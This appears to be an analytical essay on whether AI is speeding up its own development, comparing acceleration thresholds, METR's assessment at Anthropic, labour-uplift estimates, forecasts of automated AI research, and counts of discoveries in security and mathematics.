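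The proposed threshold is progress at five times the trend for at least three months, measured by the ECI scores of one company's successive record-setting models. Anterola and colleagues applied it to Mythos Preview, reading the scores from a graph in Anthropic's report on the model:

(161 − 145) points ÷ 134 days × 365 = 43.6 points a year

The baseline was the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 16.4 points a year. Progress to Mythos was therefore 2.66 times as fast as the baseline. Measured from Opus 4.6, 61 days earlier, it was 3.29 times as fast, still well below five times.

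Because this calculation uses only two scores, it cannot distinguish a jump from a break. It is also sensitive to small errors. If each score is off by 2 points, the factor of 2.66 is typically off by about 0.5.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is backward-looking. The gain in a new model comes from research done before that model existed, so its own help with research shows up only in its successors. They think this is a reason for every company to accept the threshold as a minimum, since anything that crosses it has clearly sped up. But the threshold gives a late warning, because by the time it could apply, AI would have advanced as much as the old trend would have predicted for 15 months. At 16 points a year, that is 20 points, the distance on the public ECI from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

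They would also apply the threshold whatever the cause of the speed-up, because faster progress brings other AI risks sooner even when it comes from more computing power. This removes the hardest judgment in Anthropic's version, but crossing the threshold would no longer show whether AI is speeding up its own development.

### METR's forecasting study

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a speed-up for use in forecasts. With the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. A threefold speed-up meant that effective compute would grow as much within some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge when two models were equally good,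 partly by their economic value, since no single benchmark could compare models so far apart.

The experts' median probability of a threefold speed-up was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR also asked how various test results would change these forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median would barely change, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' would rise to 18%. Both groups thought that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would tell them little, because many already expected it by 2027. If a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts considered a threefold speed-up more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

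The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold speed-up. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small, some answers differed by orders of magnitude, and participants may have understood the definition differently.

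### How the baseline changes the answer

The definitions differ in what they measure, how long the speed-up must last and what they compare it with.

| Definition | Measure | Pace required | For how long | Baseline | Extra progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Generations of models | 5 times | Several months | 2024 | About 1 year |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Effective compute | 2 times | 1 year | 2018 to early 2024 | 1 year |
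| METR, August 2025 | Effective compute | 3 times | 2 years | 2018 to early 2024 | 4 years |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capabilities as a whole | 2 times | Not specified | Rate without AI, and fastest earlier rate | Not specified |
| Anterola and colleagues, July 2026 | ECI of one company's models | 5 times | 3 months | Fixed: 2018–24 or 2024 | 1 year |

The last column shows the extra progress beyond the old trend, measured in years of progress at the old pace. METR's definition requires four times as much extra progress as most of the others, although its factor of three is lower than OpenAI's five.

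The choice of baseline rate can matter as much as the speed-up factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives four different rates of progress for frontier models, depending on the period. If the pace is now 26 ECI points a year, how much progress has sped up, if at all, depends on which of those rates is the baseline.

| Baseline period | Points a year | Measured speed-up at 26 points a year | Pace needed for a doubling | Pace needed for five times |
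|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to April 2024 | 8.4 | 3.1 times | 17 | 42 |
| 2019 to 2025 | 10.0 | 2.6 times | 20 | 50 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 13.1 | 2.0 times | 26 | 66 |
| April 2024 to 2025 | 16.4 | 1.6 times | 33 | 82 |

The same progress is more than three times the first baseline but less than twice the last. Two of the definitions use the years before 2024, which are the worst measured on this index, with only a handful of models between 2019 and 2023. OpenAI's baseline year, 2024, includes the break.

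A baseline that moves forward with time is even worse. If the pace rises by 25% every year and an observer compares each year with the average of the previous three, the measured speed-up is always about 1.5 times. After five years the pace has tripled, but the observer has never measured a doubling. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed period for this reason. Anthropic's July threshold also stays fixed once someone decides when AI began to contribute significantly, but that date is disputed. If AI was already a large help in 2025, that year's fast progress does not belong in the baseline, and the threshold is lower.

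METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, and Mowshowitz gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic's pace had already doubled in early 2024, as the frontier's did on the ECI, the same finding would mean a roughly fourfold speed-up over the period before 2024, with a range of about 2.5 to 6 times. That entire range is above a doubling, whereas the range METR reported goes as low as 1.3.

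## Evidence from inside AI developers

Outsiders can test a model only when its developer releases it, and by then the company's own researchers may have been using it for weeks or months. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They think AI companies are best placed to track this, but that the companies may be reluctant to share their findings. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study its internal records, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

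### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR was not paid, but it got free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor was given a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

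Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because METR is unsure how far gains on these tasks carry over to other work.

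The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

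The interval of 1.5–2.8 covers only the error in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and according to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any speed-up. Companies have more scores than outsiders do but no better scale for measuring them, so inside access doesn't help much with this problem.

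METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies, in which case the combined figure is the less reliable one.

The inside data were most useful for ruling out a possible cause of the acceleration. When Mythos Preview appeared, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have used far more computing power than usual, in which case progress could slow again later. Outsiders had no reliable figures to check this. METR saw the figures and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration.

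METR is much less sure how much AI contributed. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

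Readers cannot check the 80% figure, because METR had to leave out most of the evidence behind it. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR criticised them anyway, which is some reason to trust its judgment on the evidence it could not publish.

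### What the unreleased models added

By spring 2026, the data already suggested that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an excerpt from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, reports that with a break at Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, the pace rose from 14.8 to 29.6 points a year, a factor of 2.0. METR's figure is almost the same, at 1.9, with a break at nearly the same date and six more months of data.

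The later data were still valuable, because in April a one-off jump explained the scores about as well. Suppose the old pace was 15.3 points a year and the new one is 29. By Anthropic's estimate, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old line. The gains since October 2025 would then be as follows:

| Date | Old trend continues | Jump of 5.8 points in April, then old pace | Trend break in October 2025 |
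|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 7.7 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| July 2026 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| October 2026 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

In April the jump and the break differ by one point, which is less than the error in a single score. By October they differ by eight points, which is about half a year of progress at the old pace.

The estimates also changed during the autumn. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in a later report on a Haiku model. The estimate reached 1.9 when METR added recent unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once at Mythos and then returned to its old pace, but not when the unreleased models are included.

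METR dated each model by when it became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so that unreleased and public models could be placed on the same timeline. Not all of the added points are new evidence. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and takes them to be other versions of the same underlying models. Their scores differ from those of their public counterparts by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. The case for a trend break therefore depends mainly on the few newest models, as it does with public data, though insiders see those models sooner.

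### What Anthropic said in August

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated more cautiously that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, with models scoring too high for the tests to measure further gains.

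METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that the speed-up was 1.97 by one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

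The public statement may have been correct. It covered only the speedup in research due to AI, while METR's doubling in November includes all causes. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it contributes a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, which is still below two. But readers could not tell from the statement whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97. Anthropic has a safety threshold at a factor of two, so outsiders could not tell whether to expect the company to cross it within weeks or within years.

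In its review of the report, published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even if they had plausibly already crossed the company's threshold. That week, according to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic's public position had moved from "not yet" to perhaps very soon in about three months, and outsiders had little public evidence with which to follow the change.

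### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Researchers' work is only one of several inputs to progress, so AI has to multiply that work by much more than two to double the pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, has estimated how large that multiple must be.

Cotra treats effective compute as training compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so they must improve more than twice as fast as before. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

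Anthropic's older figures lead to a similar result. According to its 2025 policy, effective compute grew 35-fold a year, with computing power contributing a factor of 4.2 and better methods a factor of 8.4. In natural logarithms, the total is 3.56, of which computing power contributes 1.43 and better methods 2.13. If the total doubled to 7.13 and computing power still contributed 1.43, better methods would have to contribute 5.69, or 2.7 times as much as before.

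Next, Cotra assumes that finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments in equal measure:

rate of discovery = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics in which more of one input can always make up for less of another. If AI does not increase the computing power available for experiments, multiplying discovery by some factor requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor. Increasing discovery 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times the labour, and increasing it 2.7 times requires about 7 times the labour.

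Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Before AI helped, companies kept up the pace by hiring people and buying chips. The number of people is still growing at about the old rate, so the labour uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. If research inputs normally have to grow 50% a year to sustain steady progress, the uplift has to grow about 40% every three months to sustain 2.7 times that pace, which would take it from 7 to 10 in the first three months. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that today's uplift is roughly tenfold.

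The result is very sensitive to the first two steps. This table uses Anthropic's older figures and leaves out the final step:

| Speed-up of progress due to AI | Speed-up needed in better methods | Labour uplift if labour counts for half | Labour uplift if labour counts for a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1.7 times | 2.2 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 2 times | 2.7 | 7.2 | 19 |
| 3 times | 4.3 | 19 | 82 |

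The uplift required to produce a speed-up that would not surprise METR ranges from about 2 to 19, even with equal weights. Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12, but many other values would also have fit such a wide range, so the match is weak confirmation. Researchers would also need less help from AI to produce the same speed-up if Anthropic moved computing power from other work into experiments.

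A tenfold uplift is a very strong claim. Cotra compares it to every researcher thinking, reading, holding meetings and doing everything else ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since people on large teams get in each other's way.

### Why automation can rise without faster progress

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. By comparison, Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters should reconsider long timelines once AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extends Anthropic's trend and expects Claude to lead research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and plausibly to do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

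The share of work that AI has automated does not measure how much faster research is going. If AI took over 26% of the work completely and did it instantly, while the rest took people as long as before, researchers would finish the same projects in 74% of the time, a labour uplift of 1.35. With labour counting for half, better methods would arrive 1.16 times as fast, and on Anthropic's older figures total progress would be only 1.1 times as fast. AI would have to take over 90% of the work to produce a tenfold uplift this way. If the true uplift is anywhere near ten, most of it must come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which the 26% does not count.

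The same limit applies to single steps. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic repeatedly tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If running such code takes up a tenth of an experiment's time, the first result makes the experiment 7% faster and the second makes it 11% faster, even though the second speedup is about 17 times as large.

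The extra work may also be worth less. Researchers used to skip the experiments they thought least promising, so the additional ones AI has made practical will yield less on average than those they were already running. And if new ideas are becoming harder to find, some of AI's help only prevents a slowdown. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace. Automation could then rise every month while the index climbed at the same rate as before, and measuring AI's contribution would require an estimate of progress without it.

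### Why self-reports mislead

The twelvefold uplift comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made their work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. People who enjoy using AI may be more likely to vote, and voters have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Many would not have attempted some of that work without AI, but a task that AI finishes in an hour instead of twelve counts as a twelvefold gain even if nobody would have spent twelve hours on it.

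Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, in which Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and wording, and because earlier METR research had found that people judge such effects poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially long before fully automating it. METR believes it found such a speedup in the autumn.

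METR has tried to measure directly how AI affects software developers' speed. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. When some of the same developers took part in a later study, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits the estimated cut was 4%, and that interval also included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger by early 2026, but that selection effects made its data very weak evidence of how much larger. The developers who gain most from AI may be the least willing to join a study that sometimes forbids it. An 18% cut in time is an uplift of 1.2, far below twelve, though the study tested older tools outside an AI company.

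Counts of code avoid guesswork but don't measure productivity directly. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A METR note argues that the eightfold figure makes a researcher uplift of more than twofold plausible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. On a strict definition, the claim means that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having staff who did four hours' work in every hour without it, which the post considers very unlikely.

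Another weakness of the estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work is that Anthropic's own models did the rating. If newer models apply a looser standard for what counts as leading, the share rises even if the work hasn't changed.

### Forecasts of full automation in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. One way to get this number is to take 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Even the project's most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, between 1.15-fold and 1.3-fold for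 the year.

The authors now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They used several methods:

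| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of improvement in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation shares | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Project's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

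These six forecasts are not independent, because two depend on staff polls or on the automation shares and others depend on METR's estimate. The earliest date comes from the few runs of the full model that happened to match that estimate. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that also showed a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later because those runs accelerated less steeply.

If a speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% probability beforehand, evidence has to be 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it just to make the odds even. The published AECI results, with factors as low as 1.1 under some assumptions, are not that strong. To think such a speed-up likely, someone who trusted the old model would need to give a lot of weight to METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, or conclude that the old model was badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues are looking for mistakes in it.

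In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates when AI will automate research from what happens afterwards. Better AI increases research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the strength of each link. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. On the second link, he argues that a doubling of progress without more computing power rules out the strictest views of how compute limits progress, but that a compute shortage could still set in later.

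The speed-up needs an explanation even if AI did not cause it. In Davidson's view, if more labour did not cause it, progress must have been easier to make than people thought, for example because reinforcement learning worked so well. That would strengthen the third link instead. In a later version, Davidson adds that the speed-up might come from better help with coding or from better research ability. The cause matters for forecasts because coding help brings diminishing gains once coding no longer holds researchers up.

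### Evidence that real work lags behind

Naam had argued in September, before METR published, that the loop from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model of this loop, let r be the fraction of each gain that comes back as a further gain. The rate of progress then settles at 1/(1 − r) times the rate without the loop, provided r is below 1, the point at which the loop sustains itself. Naam's claim therefore implies an r of 0.1 to 0.2, which speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 to 1.25. METR's estimates imply a factor of 1.7, which requires an r of about 0.4.

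If METR is right, the loop is at least twice as strong as Naam believed, but less than half as strong as a self-sustaining loop. This comparison assumes that the loop's effects have settled and that r stays fixed. Both assumptions are doubtful because the automated share of research rose from almost nothing to a quarter in half a year. Naam also acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

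In November, Naam examined how well AI does the tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google give it. Extending METR's trend with ECI scores gives a frontier time horizon of 26.7 hours in September, at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). If AI is that unreliable on real tasks, people still have to direct and check almost everything it does.

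Suppose an automated researcher needs to complete a month of work, about 170 hours, with 80% reliability. Reaching that from 12 minutes takes nearly ten doublings. At the recent pace on METR's tests, one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take until about the middle of 2029. It would take longer at the slower pace Naam found at OpenAI. This estimate is the clearest numerical conflict with a forecast of 2027.

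Naam's critics objected that the ECI may be a poor basis for comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some real tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks could make the measured horizon much shorter. If 15% of the tasks people assign cannot be done as described, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and the horizon at 94% success is much shorter than at 80%. But impossible tasks would explain slow growth only if people were also assigning more of them over time, or assigning harder tasks as their tools improved.

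Naam used hardly any Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures. The strongest evidence of a speed-up therefore comes from Anthropic, while the strongest evidence against it comes from two other companies. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by publishing success rates on its internal tasks, which would reveal less about its methods than the estimates of algorithmic progress it redacted.

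Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders could test this by asking a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that is too new to be in its training data. The result would not depend on staff opinions or company records, though a test of a single method would be weak evidence about research in general. Failure would not contradict METR's estimate, since a model can save its users much time on experiments that people designed and still be poor at choosing which experiments to run. The test would need a newer discovery for each generation of models.

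## Counts of discoveries in mathematics, security and software

If AI is speeding up research, people outside the companies should also see new findings arrive faster. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examines every public series of discoveries that METR could find, looking for a change of slope around January 2026. METR counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI. It found a sharp speed-up in software security, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in the design of faster algorithms.

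### What METR found in August 2026

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. Public databases add an entry for each one when its finder or the software's maker discloses it. The last column of this table assumes the same rate for the rest of 2026.

| Vulnerabilities disclosed in | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
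| cURL, a data transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

OpenSSL had 39 new entries by 5 August. At its 2025 rate it would have had three or four, so the increase cannot be luck. METR confirmed that AI found 18 of the 39. At Microsoft, only 26 of the 1,927 entries mention AI. Either most finders used AI without saying so, or something else raised the count, such as companies paying for more conventional checks because they fear attackers who use AI. Microsoft told customers in July to expect more security updates because AI helps defenders find more problems, which favours the first explanation.

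METR was less sure about mathematics. The best baselines are lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up in advance, but few of those problems are solved in any year. By August, AI had helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, from a 1998 list by Stephen Smale, and one and a half problems from a list of 100 kept by Ben Green. Mathematicians had resolved 13 of Green's problems in 2019–25, just under two a year. METR knew of three more since then, including the half. At the old rate, there would be about a one in eight chance of three or more in eight months.

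Thomas Bloom's website has a longer list, with hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The rate of solutions rose in 2024 and again in 2026. METR called this series very weak evidence because it could not explain the first rise and had to guess the solution dates from the papers that the website cites.

Records for faster algorithms showed no clear change. The most informative series is for Stockfish, a chess program. Testers play each new version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine. Since 2013, Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength. If that pace had doubled in January, it would have gained about 30 extra points by August, many times the measurement error from 20,000 games.

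The other series are weaker evidence. Gurobi, which makes software for planning and scheduling problems, publishes one speed comparison a year, and METR's latest figure was for 2025, so the series could not have shown a break in 2026. The matrix-multiplication exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size. Its record last fell in 2024 and has fallen only six times since 2010, so eight months without a new record is normal. In the nanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Progress picked up in September 2025 after eight slow months, but competitors credited AI in only five improvements.

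METR finds the lack of a speed-up puzzling. In January 2026, researchers reported beating the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing power.

### What the counts mix together

A count of discoveries rises when people search more, even if they are no better at searching. In April, Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which would have raised the count even with a mediocre tool. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call announced solutions in mathematics "a numerator without a denominator", because AI users publish their successes and not their failures.

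In October, OpenAI disclosed how many problems its model had attempted. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and fully solved about 6%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). At the same success rate, a tenth of the attempts would have given OpenAI about 37 results to announce.

Lists of open problems also attract attempts to solve them. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field". Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until Bloom's website popularised them. The website may therefore have caused some of the rise in 2024 that METR could not explain.

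More searching can also produce a burst that fades. Suppose a program contains 60 old flaws that a new tool can find, and its programmers add six new ones a year. The number of flaws found each year goes from 6 to 66 and back to 6. This is a level jump in the running total, but during the first year nobody could tell it from a trend break. Good open problems may run out in a similar way. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that people are now mining them "in a non-renewable fashion".

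Public records also date a discovery by its disclosure, which can come years later. Microsoft releases its fixes in batches and dates each vulnerability by the date of its fix. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on its 372 problems, so a daily chart of solutions has a large spike that reflects a publishing decision. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's website between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Bloom warns on the site that these dates don't measure how quickly people are solving problems.

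Secrecy, by contrast, makes progress look slower. AI companies gain prestige from publishing solutions to Erdős problems, but publishing a cheaper way to train models would help their competitors. They do disclose some such gains, as when OpenAI said that work by GPT-5.6 Sol had made its text generation over 15% more efficient. But a flat count of published advances in algorithms is weak evidence about research inside the companies, where a takeoff would probably start.

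### Severe and exploited vulnerabilities

Counts also give equal weight to trivial and important discoveries, as totals of eighteenth-century patents did. In security, there are two ways to check for this.

METR found that severe vulnerabilities increased, but generally less than minor ones. cURL is an exception, though its numbers are small. Its vulnerabilities rated "low" rose from 7 in 2025 to 22 by late June 2026, while more serious ones rose from 2 to 14. Only three of those 14 show any sign that AI found them, so AI's known contribution to cURL's count was mostly minor flaws.

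The other is to count the vulnerabilities that attackers actually use. The security company VulnCheck found that disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but exploited ones rose only 10%. The ratio of exploited to disclosed vulnerabilities therefore fell by about a quarter. Part of the rise in disclosures may be flaws that attackers would never bother with.

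However, attackers often begin to exploit a vulnerability months or years after its disclosure, as VulnCheck points out, so the count of exploited vulnerabilities may still catch up. It could also stay low because defenders found and fixed the dangerous flaws first, in which case the extra discoveries were valuable. The check is a good way to expose an inflated count, but it takes a year or two.

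### From three problems to thirty-two

The evidence for a speed-up in mathematics was weak in August and overwhelming by December. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

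The recent pace is 16 times that of the record year and at least 68 times the average for 1992–2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which can come from luck, made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, which relies on the habits of a whole profession instead of one person's taste. This keeps out most of the obscure problems that inflate other counts, but it has weaknesses. A problem with a well-known name is easier to count than one that every author describes differently. Large fields write more papers, so their problems rank higher. Timing matters too. A problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions than one still open in 2025, and a new solution brings a burst of attention. Unless the ranking corrects for this, it favours recently solved problems.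 But even to bring the pace down to twice that of the record year, 28 of the 32 would have to be on the list by mistake.

Lists compiled in other ways also show rapid change. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that importance. When Adamczewski and Bloom first tested five AI models with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%) and the others solved none. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed solutions to 17 of the 68 from all sources, many of them from OpenAI's release.

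ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by repeatedly asking language models which of two is more important. Its makers stress that this is not a consensus of experts, and the models may favor problems that appear often in their training data. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release alone includes proofs for 90 of the 500. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the release's 372 proofs and repaired 14 others. The withdrawals amount to a revision of less than 1%, far smaller than the revisions to estimates of British growth.

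In *TCS500 benchmark*, Koucký and Rozhoň list problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026 and record the earliest public date they can find for each solution. That date is a more accurate measure of disclosure than the date of a website update, but it cannot show when a company first had the proof.

### Why the average paper showed so little

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion on 10 June, around the start of djbinder's six months. Brand analysed twenty years of records from arXiv, the website where many scientists post their papers, and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The number of AI papers had more than quadrupled in recent years, but other fields had sped up only slightly, if at all.

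Established authors appeared on more papers, mainly because teams had grown. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, their output was roughly flat. Papers also contained no more theorems than before. Brand then had AI models check 4,800 proofs, expecting fewer mistakes if authors were already using AI to check their work. If anything, the error rate rose in 2025.

Brand suggests that researchers have limited attention, that their working habits are suited to having a few good ideas a year, and that the best models are expensive. All three would hold back the typical scientist much more than an AI company with a team assigned to famous problems.

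Brand's finding and djbinder's can both be correct, partly because Brand's tests of proofs and abstracts end in 2025 and things changed quickly after that. METR counted an average of 368 new arXiv papers a month in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) in 2025, 377 in January 2026 and 743 in July. METR counted papers rather than discoveries, but Brand had looked for this kind of increase.

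The other reason is weighting. OpenAI's 722 papers amount to less than one month's output of combinatorics papers, so they would barely change an average over all of science. Cotton was likewise too small a part of the British economy to have much effect on the overall average.

### How long rare events take to show a change

The time an observer has to wait depends on how often events happen and how much the rate rises. Suppose events arrive independently at an average of r a year, and the rate then becomes k times as high. The running total exceeds the old trend by two standard deviations after about

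4 / (r × (k − 1)²) years

This works for a doubling, but for a large rise it gives a time too short to contain more than one or two events. The last column therefore gives the average wait for three events at ten times the old rate. At the old rate, the chance of three events in that time is only about 1 in 300.

| Series | Events a year at the old rate | Wait to detect a doubling | Wait for three events after a tenfold rise |
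|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox vulnerabilities | 210 | 1 week | under a day |
| OpenSSL vulnerabilities | 6 | 8 months | under 3 weeks |
| Green's 100 problems | 1.9 | 2 years | 2 months |
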